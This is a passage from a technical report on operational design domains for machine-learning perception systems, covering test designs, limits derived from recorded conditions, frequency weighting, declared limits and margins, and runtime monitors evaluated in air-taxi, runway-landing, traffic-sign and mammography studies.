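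For example, suppose a runway marking is one pixel wide and 40 grey levels brighter than the surface, and the model can detect it only if the difference is at least 10. Scaling the brightness by *k* = 0.6 reduces the difference to 24. A blur that averages each pixel with its two neighbours across the marking reduces it from 40 to about 13. The model can detect the marking after either change alone, but not after both, because together they reduce the difference to 8.

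The engineer can shrink the box to *k* = 0.8–1.0 with up to 1 pixel of blur, where the lowest accuracy is 0.92, but this excludes two settings that pass. Alternatively, the engineer can declare a blur limit that depends on brightness, with up to 2 pixels allowed at *k* = 1.0, 1 pixel at 0.8 and none at 0.6. That keeps all six passing settings but is harder to check in operation, because someone has to measure both properties.

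### Testing fewer combinations

Five parameters at nine degrees each give 9⁵ = 59,049 settings. *Lost in Fog* reports that Alpamayo R1 takes 8 to 15 seconds per clip. Even at 8 seconds, running all 1,996 clips at every setting would take one processor about 30 years.

Testers can reduce the number by choosing which combinations to cover.

| Design | Settings | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One parameter at a time | 41 | Each degree, with everything else nominal |
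| All pairs | 81 | Every combination of degrees for any two parameters |
| All triples | 729 | Every combination of degrees for any three parameters |
| Full grid | 59,049 | Every combination |

The all-pairs design works because each setting covers ten pairs of parameters at once. If two degrees together are enough to cause a failure, at least one setting will combine them. But each pair appears with only one choice for the other three parameters, so the tester can't tell which parameters caused a low accuracy without further runs around that setting. A failure that requires three conditions may not appear at all.

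If accuracy never improves as any parameter moves away from its nominal value, accuracy within a box of settings is lowest at one of the corners. Five parameters with limits on both sides give 32 corners, so testing those would be enough to find the worst case. The assumption can fail when one change offsets another. For instance, darkening may restore some detail in an image that another change has made too bright, provided no pixel values have been clipped.

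Random settings need no such assumption. With 100 of them, the chance of hitting a failing region that fills 5% of the space is 99.4%. Small corners are much harder to find, because on average only one random setting in 100,000 puts all five parameters in a given outermost tenth of their ranges. A *Latin hypercube* spreads the settings more evenly by dividing each range into as many intervals as there are settings and using each interval once. One hundred settings then include 100 different brightness values, although some combinations of brightness and blur may still be missing.

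The tester can also give each image a different setting and fit a smooth function to the results. A function with terms for brightness, blur and their product can represent the interaction above. Fitting a function takes far fewer runs than measuring accuracy at every setting, but a function that is too smooth will hide a small failing region. The fit matters most near the estimated boundary, so the tester can check it with extra runs there.

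### Deriving the domain from recorded conditions

Some combinations never occur, so testing them wastes effort. The method of Christensen and colleagues, which gives each possible condition an affinity to the recorded ones, can leave such combinations out. It proceeds as follows:

1. Separate the records that belong in the domain from any known to lie outside it, and set some of the first group aside.
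2. Merge records that are closer together than the sensors can distinguish.
3. Centre a bell-shaped function on each remaining record. Its width depends on the distance to the nearest other record, with isolated records getting narrower functions. The greatest width is √(ln *N*) times the median of those distances, or about 2.6 times for *N* = 1,000 records.
4. Combine the functions into one affinity between 0 and 1. If a known outside point scores too high, narrow the function that contributes most there, and repeat until all such points score low enough.
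5. Choose the threshold from the records set aside. To exclude at most 5% of future valid records, with 999 set aside, take the 50th-lowest score.

Christensen and colleagues prove that step 4 always ends. The guarantee in step 5 holds only if future records come from the same distribution as those set aside. It limits only wrongful exclusion, so the method could still admit conditions that don't belong.

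The method for deriving the domain was first tested on artificial domains with known boundaries and 1,000 records each. For two separate discs, the overlap between the derived and true domains was 0.855. The convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes around all the records, scored 0.488 because it also filled the gap between the discs. For a banana-shaped domain, the method scored 0.775 and the convex hull 0.338.

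The method performed much worse in five dimensions. With a fixed threshold of 0.5 and the standard width rule, the overlap was at most 0.029 because the method also included most of the surrounding space. The threshold from step 5 worked far better, excluding at least 93.6% of the outside points across three artificial domains, including a five-dimensional one.

The aviation test used 622,110 recorded states from a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Over 99.9% of the conditions the method accepted were inside the known domain. But with a threshold meant to exclude at most 10% of future records, it accepted only 59.2% of the test conditions inside that domain, because the recorded states included none from large parts of it.

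In a separate test, all states with less than 300 feet of vertical separation and at most 8 seconds to the closest approach were removed from the data. The hull still included 54.7% of test points from this dangerous region. The new method included 4.2%, or 0.55% when it was also given the removed states as examples of points outside the domain.

In the brightness example, the method could leave out dark, blurred images if none appeared in the recordings, and would include them if they were common, however badly the classifier performed on them. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that dense data do not show that a condition is safe. An engineer could supply the settings where the classifier failed a test as outside points. The method would then exclude those points, but it gives no guarantee about the untested settings between them.

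### Attaching frequencies to conditions

Removing duplicate records keeps the shape of the domain but discards how often each condition occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) keeps these frequencies and uses them to select and weight test cases. Its probabilistic model starts from an ontology, a structured description of the things that can occur, their properties and their relations. It divides these into classes, such as heavy rain at dusk, and assigns each class a probability.

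The engineer first states how often each property occurs on its own, then describes how the properties depend on each other. Some dependencies are strict rules, such as no snow in warm weather, and others are approximate, such as temperature following the time of day. An algorithm then finds a joint distribution that keeps the stated frequencies and fits the dependencies as closely as possible.

Suppose it snows 5% of the time and is warm 60% of the time. If a tester sampled the two independently, 3% of the test cases would have snow in warm weather. Under the rule, the algorithm assigns all the snow to cold weather, so 5% of cases are cold with snow, 35% are cold without it and 60% are warm.

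A model's assessment can change with how often each kind of input occurs. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, and 86% with the numbers reversed. At the actual ratio in Germany, which Wiesbrock puts at four cats to three dogs, it is 90.7%. Testers can likewise re-weight existing results to match the frequencies in service, but they must recalculate the uncertainty, since a condition that is common in service may have few test images.

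Wiesbrock criticises combinatorial designs, such as all-pairs, for ignoring these frequencies. The criticism is correct if the tester wants to estimate accuracy in service, but a tester looking for failing combinations also needs to test rare combinations, which sampling by frequency would mostly miss.

The classes should be fine enough that the failure rate is about the same throughout each one. For brightness, the classes would be wide on the plateau of the response curve and narrower on its slopes. Wiesbrock has modelled a simple railway environment with tracks, signals, weather and road crossings, and generated scenes from it. A thorough test on a concrete AI system has not yet been done.

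### Worst-case and weighted limits

Within a worst-case limit, the model must reach the required level at every setting in the domain. Within a weighted limit, it must reach that level only on average, weighted by how often each setting occurs. Suppose 10% of the images the imaginary classifier receives have *k* = 0.6, 10% have 2 pixels of blur, and all others are nominal. If darkness and blur occur independently, 1% of images have both, and the weighted accuracy is 0.941. If they always occur together, as when a camera uses long exposures at dusk, 10% have both, and the weighted accuracy is 0.933.

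Both averages meet a required accuracy of 0.90, although accuracy on the dark, blurred images is 0.78. A worst-case limit would exclude those images in either case, and it stays valid when the frequencies change. The weighted accuracy, however, would fall below 0.90 if darkness and blur always occurred together and affected more than about 29% of the input, as they might in winter.

The weighted limit is better for predicting the total number of errors over a year. It also prevents a combination of conditions that almost never occurs from ruling out a useful range. But it lets good results in common conditions offset poor results in rarer ones, and the two sets of conditions may affect different people.

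Wiesbrock gives the example of a system that may miss a person on the railway track at most once in 100 million cases. If it misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million, the average for groups of equal size is almost exactly at the limit. The system is still unacceptable, because it misses people with dark skin twice as often as the limit allows. Wiesbrock therefore requires each group to meet the limit separately, with the other conditions weighted by how often they occur for that group.

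Separate requirements need more data. If *p*₀ is the highest permitted failure rate and *p* the rate the engineer expects, Wiesbrock gives the number of test cases as

*n* ≥ (*z*₁₋α√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*₁₋β√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)))² / (*p* − *p*₀)²

Here α is the risk of rejecting a model that is as good as expected, β is the risk of accepting one that fails at the rate *p*₀, and the *z* values come from the normal distribution. With *p*₀ = 0.10, *p* = 0.05, α = 20% and β = 5%, each group needs 184 cases. If *p*₀ is one in 100 million and *p* is half that, each group needs about 2 billion cases.

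For most applications, an engineer can combine the two kinds of limit by setting a minimum for every declared condition and group and a stricter requirement for the weighted average. The weights should also reflect the harm from an error. If a missed stop signal is far more dangerous than a slight drift in the lane, counting each as one error would understate the risk at stop signals, even if the frequencies were accurate.

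## From measured edges to declared limits and checks in service

The imaginary classifier's dark edge, *k* = 0.585, was measured on photographs that a tester darkened. A live image has no unaltered original to compare it with, so nobody can read *k* from it. The engineer has to convert the edge into a quantity they can measure in service, then decide how far inside it to set the declared limit.

### From a brightness factor to a light level

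If the test photographs have a mean pixel value of 120 on the scale from 0 to 255, darkening them to *k* = 0.585 lowers the mean to about 70. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) use the mean pixel value to measure brightness for a camera that looks for people below a landing air taxi. Their software converts each image to greyscale, averages the pixels and divides by 255, so a mean of 70 becomes about 0.27.

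The conversion is only approximate, because 120 is an average over photographs of different brightness. Suppose half of them have a mean brightness of 80 and half a mean of 160. A limit of 70 corresponds to *k* = 0.875 for the darker half and *k* = 0.44 for the brighter half. If accuracy depends on how far the tester darkened each photograph, brighter photographs at *k* = 0.44 fall within the limit although the response curve gives an accuracy of about 0.81 there, while darker ones at *k* = 0.8 fall outside it although the curve gives 0.94.

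A better method is to record the brightness of every altered image, group the images by that value and calculate the accuracy of each group. This needs no new runs if the tester has kept the individual results. It also avoids an error caused by clipping in brightened images. Multiplying a mean brightness of 120 by the bright edge of 1.45 gives 174, but the actual mean is lower if any pixels have clipped at 255.

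Automatic exposure can hold the mean pixel value near 120 well into dusk, so that value alone does not measure the light in the scene. The monitor should also read the exposure time and gain, or use a separate light sensor.

### Why the limit lies inside the edge

At the measured edge, accuracy is only just high enough, and only for the test images. The table adds allowances for what could be worse in service. The sampling allowance comes from the lower-bound edge of about 0.63, and the other three are invented for illustration.

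| Allowance | Grey levels | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|
| Measured edge, *k* = 0.585 | – | 70 |
| Sampling error | 6 | 76 |
| Difference between synthetic and real dark images | 6 | 82 |
| Camera ageing before the next inspection | 5 | 87 |
| Delay: 6 seconds while brightness falls by 1.5 levels per second | 9 | 96 |

The allowance for synthetic images should come from a comparison with real dark photographs, since darkening images without adding noise tends to put the edge too low. Camera ageing needs an allowance even if the monitor measures brightness from the same camera that the model uses. The monitor can detect the darkening caused by a lens that has lost transparency, but scratches and sensor noise can make an image harder to classify without changing its brightness.

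Because of the delay, the handover to a pilot or another system has to start at the 96 boundary to be complete by the 87 boundary. Torens and colleagues likewise suggest warning boundaries that allow for the time a person or a recovery function needs to act. They also warn against frequent switching between the model and its fallback. An engineer could prevent this by letting the model resume only above a higher value, such as 105.

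These margins exclude many images that the imaginary classifier would get right. Between *k* = 0.585 and *k* = 0.8 (a brightness of 96), it classifies 90% to 94% of images correctly. Adding all the allowances together is also cautious, because they will rarely all be needed at once.

### Declared limits for an air taxi and a helicopter

Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) based their limits on the available training data and engineering judgement. They allowed the aircraft to fly as high as 100 metres and as fast as 15 metres per second, with the camera tilted by up to 45°. The detector's operational design domain was narrower, covering heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second and camera tilts of up to 10°.

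They made twelve drone flights, some outside these limits, and labelled 587 randomly chosen images. Eleven of the flights had mannequins on the ground. Across all 587 images, precision (the share of detections that were correct) was 0.74 and recall was 0.51. On the images inside the declared domain, precision was 0.96 and recall was 0.87.

The limits therefore excluded much of the poor performance, but the test did not locate any edges. For example, no planned flight altitude lay between 40 and 80 metres, so the results can't show whether the upper limit of 50 metres is cautious or generous. Even inside the limits, recall was 0.87 per image, so the detector missed about one mannequin in eight.

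*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* sets a lower and an upper bound for each of the model's 14 flight parameters. The bounds apply at each of the 25 time steps in the model's input. If a value falls outside its bounds, the software still produces a weight but marks it as invalid.

A bound may be narrower than the range the sensor can deliver because the data sets have too few examples from part of that range or because the model performs poorly there. The rules can also combine parameters, so the limit on one can depend on the value of another. The system includes a separate detector for unfamiliar data, which the paper leaves for later work.

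Its accuracy requirement makes a less cautious allowance for sampling error. The mean error on the test set must be below 3% of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight, but the true error over the whole domain may be up to 5% higher than the measured one, which raises the limit on the true error to 3.15%. A safety margin would instead require the upper end of the confidence interval to stay below 3%. This model meets both requirements, with a measured error of 1.9% and an upper bound below 2%.

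The engineers calculated that they needed at least 1,811 test samples for this level of confidence, and they had 2,110. That is enough to estimate the average error over the whole domain, but not the error near any one bound, where an engineer would want separate test data.

### What each runtime check can see

A runtime monitor can measure a declared parameter, look for unfamiliar inputs or apply a threshold to the model's confidence score.

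Measuring the parameter is the simplest check, and an operator can understand the result. It catches violations of the declared limits if a sensor measures the parameter. It misses errors inside the limits and every condition that nobody declared. DLR's monitor checks altitude, speed, tilt and position this way, using the flight controller's sensors and a terrain map.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares new images with the training images. DLR's version calculates each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (which falls when contrast is low) and share of pixels that lie on edges. It fits a distribution to each property over the training images and rejects images with values in the tails. It also uses the Mahalanobis distance across all four properties, which accounts for correlations between them, so it can reject an image whose values are each only slightly unusual but rarely occur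 together.

For the last flight, the DLR team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a sensor fault. Brightness, saturation and entropy stayed much the same, so a brightness limit would not have detected the fault. But the edge value was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it. The test covered one emulated fault over one airfield, and it compared image properties without measuring how many people the detector missed.

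A confidence threshold needs no extra sensor. It can catch an image that is difficult for a reason nobody specified, but it misses confident mistakes. A threshold of 0.9 corresponds to 90% accuracy only if the model is still calibrated in the current conditions.

Detectors have a further gap, because an object they miss has no score. A landing system that expects exactly one runway can treat an empty result as a warning, but for the air taxi an empty result means that the landing site is clear. Raising the confidence threshold would remove more detections and make the aircraft more likely to land near a person.

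### The landing study's three monitors

Dario and colleagues connected three monitors in series around their runway detector. The first checks position and attitude, and the second checks the same four image properties as DLR's. The third examines the logits in the network's output rather than applying a confidence threshold. It records the logits of correct detections on the training images, divides them into clusters and encloses each cluster in a box. It rejects a new detection whose logits fall outside all the boxes.

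They measured three shares of all test images. *Safety gain* is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitor rejects. *Residual hazard* is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitor accepts. *Availability cost* is the share that the model gets right and the monitor rejects. The table gives their results for the unaltered images, and its last column can be calculated from the others.

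| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Network output | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors removed nearly half of the errors, but they also rejected 40.8% of the images. The error rate among the remaining images was only slightly lower than among all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have given a safety gain of about 8.2%, not far below the measured 9.7%.

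The first two monitors were barely better than chance on these images. Errors occurred in 22% and 21% of the images they rejected, compared with 20.2% of all images. For the output monitor, the figure was 38%. Dario and colleagues take the combined gain, which is close to the sum of the separate gains, as evidence that the monitors complement each other, but this evidence is weakened by how little the first two improved on random rejection.

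The monitors' ranking reversed on altered images. At the mildest brightness change, the image-property monitor caught 85% of the errors and the output monitor caught 23%. At the strongest, they caught 100% and 34%. On images with the strongest random noise, the output monitor caught only 6% of the errors. The position monitor could not react to any of these changes.

The image-property monitor was also poor at detecting a medium blur like that of frosted glass. This blur raised the detector's failure rate to 38.6%, but the monitor rejected 19.4% of the images, almost the same share as without blur. DLR's taped lens was easy to detect with the same four properties, so success with one kind of blur does not guarantee success with another.

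Dario and colleagues consider the monitored system's availability too low for safety-critical use. The high rejection rates on altered images may be tolerable if such images are rare, as they argue, but the 31.1% loss of availability occurs on ordinary test images.

### Comparing batches with the training data

SafeML, a family of monitoring methods, compares a batch of recent inputs with the training data by measuring the distance between their distributions, for example the largest gap between their cumulative curves. The original method gave a yes-or-no answer. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, convert the distance into an expected error rate. They build batches with known shares of incorrect predictions, measure the distance for each batch and fit a curve to the results.

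An operator can choose a stricter threshold where errors matter more, such as near a school. The estimate doesn't show which image in the batch the model is likely to get wrong.

The test used batches of 50 traffic-sign images. The researchers calibrated the estimate on images with artificial fog and frost. With a threshold of 0.5 and a common distance measure, Anderson–Darling, the monitor rejected 10 new batches with these corruptions, 4 of them wrongly, and missed two bad batches. With motion blur and defocus, which were absent from the calibration, it rejected 15 batches, 7 of them wrongly, and missed no bad batches.

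These numbers are too small to rank the six distance measures that Farhad and colleagues compared. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov measure appears to have made no false rejections on the fog and frost batches, but that result may contain a misprint, because its published counts imply 12 bad batches while the counts for the other measures imply 8 or 9.

With a threshold of 0.4 there were many more bad batches, and the Anderson–Darling estimate caught 114 of the 135 while wrongly rejecting 19 others. SafeML's earlier fixed thresholds did much worse, and even after adjustment they missed at least 100 bad batches with every measure tested.

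Waiting for a batch also adds delay. DLR's detector processes up to 15 images per second, so a batch of 50 takes at least 3.3 seconds. If brightness falls by 1.5 levels per second, the margin must be 5 levels wider. Consecutive video frames are much more alike than separately chosen photographs, so a monitor calibrated on photographs may behave differently on video.

### Zones on the score axis

The zones described so far are ranges of a condition such as brightness, but engineers can also divide the model's output score into zones. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this for two commercial systems that search mammograms for breast cancer. The software may act alone when a score is low enough to fall in the rule-out zone or high enough to fall in the rule-in zone. A radiologist must review the cases in the grey zone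 between them.

The user sets a reliability target for each safe zone. The target is the minimum share of cases that must be cancer-free in the rule-out zone or have cancer in the rule-in zone. The software then searches the test scores for the widest zones that meet the targets.

The test set contained 400 malignant and 600 benign cases. The first system separated the two groups better overall, with an AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.928 against 0.882 for the second. At the strictest setting, which allows no missed cancers in the test set, the first system ruled out 167 cases and the second 290, a difference of 123 (95% interval 87 to 150).

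The ranking reversed because the two measures depend on different cases. AUC compares all malignant cases with all benign ones. The strictest rule-out zone ends at the lowest score of any malignant case, so one cancer with an unusually low score can make it much smaller. With targets below 95%, the first system's grey zone shrank faster.

The strictest setting can also miss cancers, despite its name. If future cancers come from the same distribution as the 400 in the test, either system would miss about one in 401 on average, because that is the chance that a new cancer scores below the lowest of the 400. Kim and colleagues warn that strict thresholds depend on the few cases in the tails of the distribution.

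The share of cases in a score zone that are malignant also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a rule-in zone contains half of all malignant cases and 2% of benign ones. In a test set with 40% malignant cases, 94% of the cases in this zone are malignant. With the same model and threshold, only about 20% of the cases in the zone are malignant if 1% of the population has cancer.

A condition zone determines whether to use the model, and an operator can check it before the model runs. A score zone sorts the results afterwards. A system can use both, but the score threshold needs testing across the whole condition zone. In the bias-free network from the section on confidence, halving the pixel values lowers a score from 0.84 to 0.63 without changing the predicted class. A threshold of 0.8 would reject that prediction because the image is darker, even if the prediction is correct.

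### Do human descriptions of a domain fit the model?

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper for SAFECOMP 2024, Ryan and McDermid object to relying on operating domains described in words such as "fog" or "daylight". A neural network processes arrays of numbers, and conditions that are difficult for people need not be difficult for the network. Their example is a detector that labels street art on a building as a bus. A more detailed description of weather and roads would not reveal that error, and they argue that it would close a few more gaps while creating false confidence.

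Ryan and McDermid propose examining the trained model to find the domain in which it actually works, then using the gaps to plan monitors and other safeguards. Developers would retrain only if a gap was dangerous and they had no better way to manage it. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible this is, since someone has to translate the model's internal representation back into real-world conditions.

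The studies above give the objection mixed support. In the landing study, the check on declared position and attitude picked out errors little better than chance. In the air-taxi study, limits on altitude, speed and tilt separated good from poor performance quite well. Human descriptions can fit a model's behaviour, but an engineer has to measure whether they do.

The main reply is that people must be able to observe a declared limit. Before take-off, a pilot can check the forecast and the time of sunset, but cannot tell whether tomorrow's images will fall inside a region of a network's logits. EASA's guidance, as Torens and colleagues quote it, requires that a system can monitor whether its inputs are within the specified boundaries and that users receive information about unsafe conditions in time to act. In DLR's design, a warning light comes on when the monitor filters out an image, and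 a counter shows how many it has filtered out in the last 30 seconds.

A response curve partly answers the objection, because the model's behaviour determines the edge even though people choose the axis. It can't reveal a problem on an axis that nobody tested, so a brightness sweep would miss the street art. The best compromise is to declare limits that operators can observe and back them up with a monitor of the model or its inputs.

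### Changes that require new measurements

An edge belongs to one combination of model, camera and processing. If engineers change any of them, they may have to measure it again.

| Change | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| Retrained model | The response curve, its edges, calibration and any monitor that reads the network's output |
| New sensor, lens or exposure control | The curve on images from the new camera, the conversion to light levels and the limits on image properties |
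| New scaling, cropping, compression or tone curve | The curve with the new processing in place, and any monitor that reads the processed image |
| New processor, compiler or numerical precision | Outputs on the same test inputs, then the curve if they differ in a way that matters |
| New mix of cases in service | Weighted accuracy and score zones |

Ryan and McDermid note that retraining can shift the model's real domain, which would require changes to the safety measures around it. A retrained model with the same average accuracy can still have a different edge to its domain. The helicopter team stores the learned parameters separately from the program so that they can retrain without changing the code, but the new parameters still need testing.

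The DLR team replaced its camera and onboard computer before the flights described above, but some of the training images came from earlier flight tests. A brightness edge measured with the old camera might not have applied to the new one.

A change of hardware is the easiest case, because the outputs can be compared directly. The helicopter team tested nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format, and eight reproduced the trained model's outputs exactly on the test set. In the ninth, the compiler combined multiplication and addition into one instruction, which changed the rounding. A stricter compiler setting restored the match. If the outputs match exactly at every degree of a brightness sweep, the old curve is still valid. Otherwise, a paired comparison on the same images shows how far the edge has moved.

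Gradual changes are harder to notice because they give no obvious date for a new test. Advai's *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques*, a company's account of its own method, recommends re-evaluating limits continuously but gives no interval. For a camera, the ageing allowance can determine when to retest. If the allowance is 5 grey levels, an engineer can photograph a reference target under fixed light and exposure at each inspection, and remeasure the model's limits before the loss reaches 5 levels. Photographs of a finely patterned target would also reveal blur, which a brightness reading can miss.
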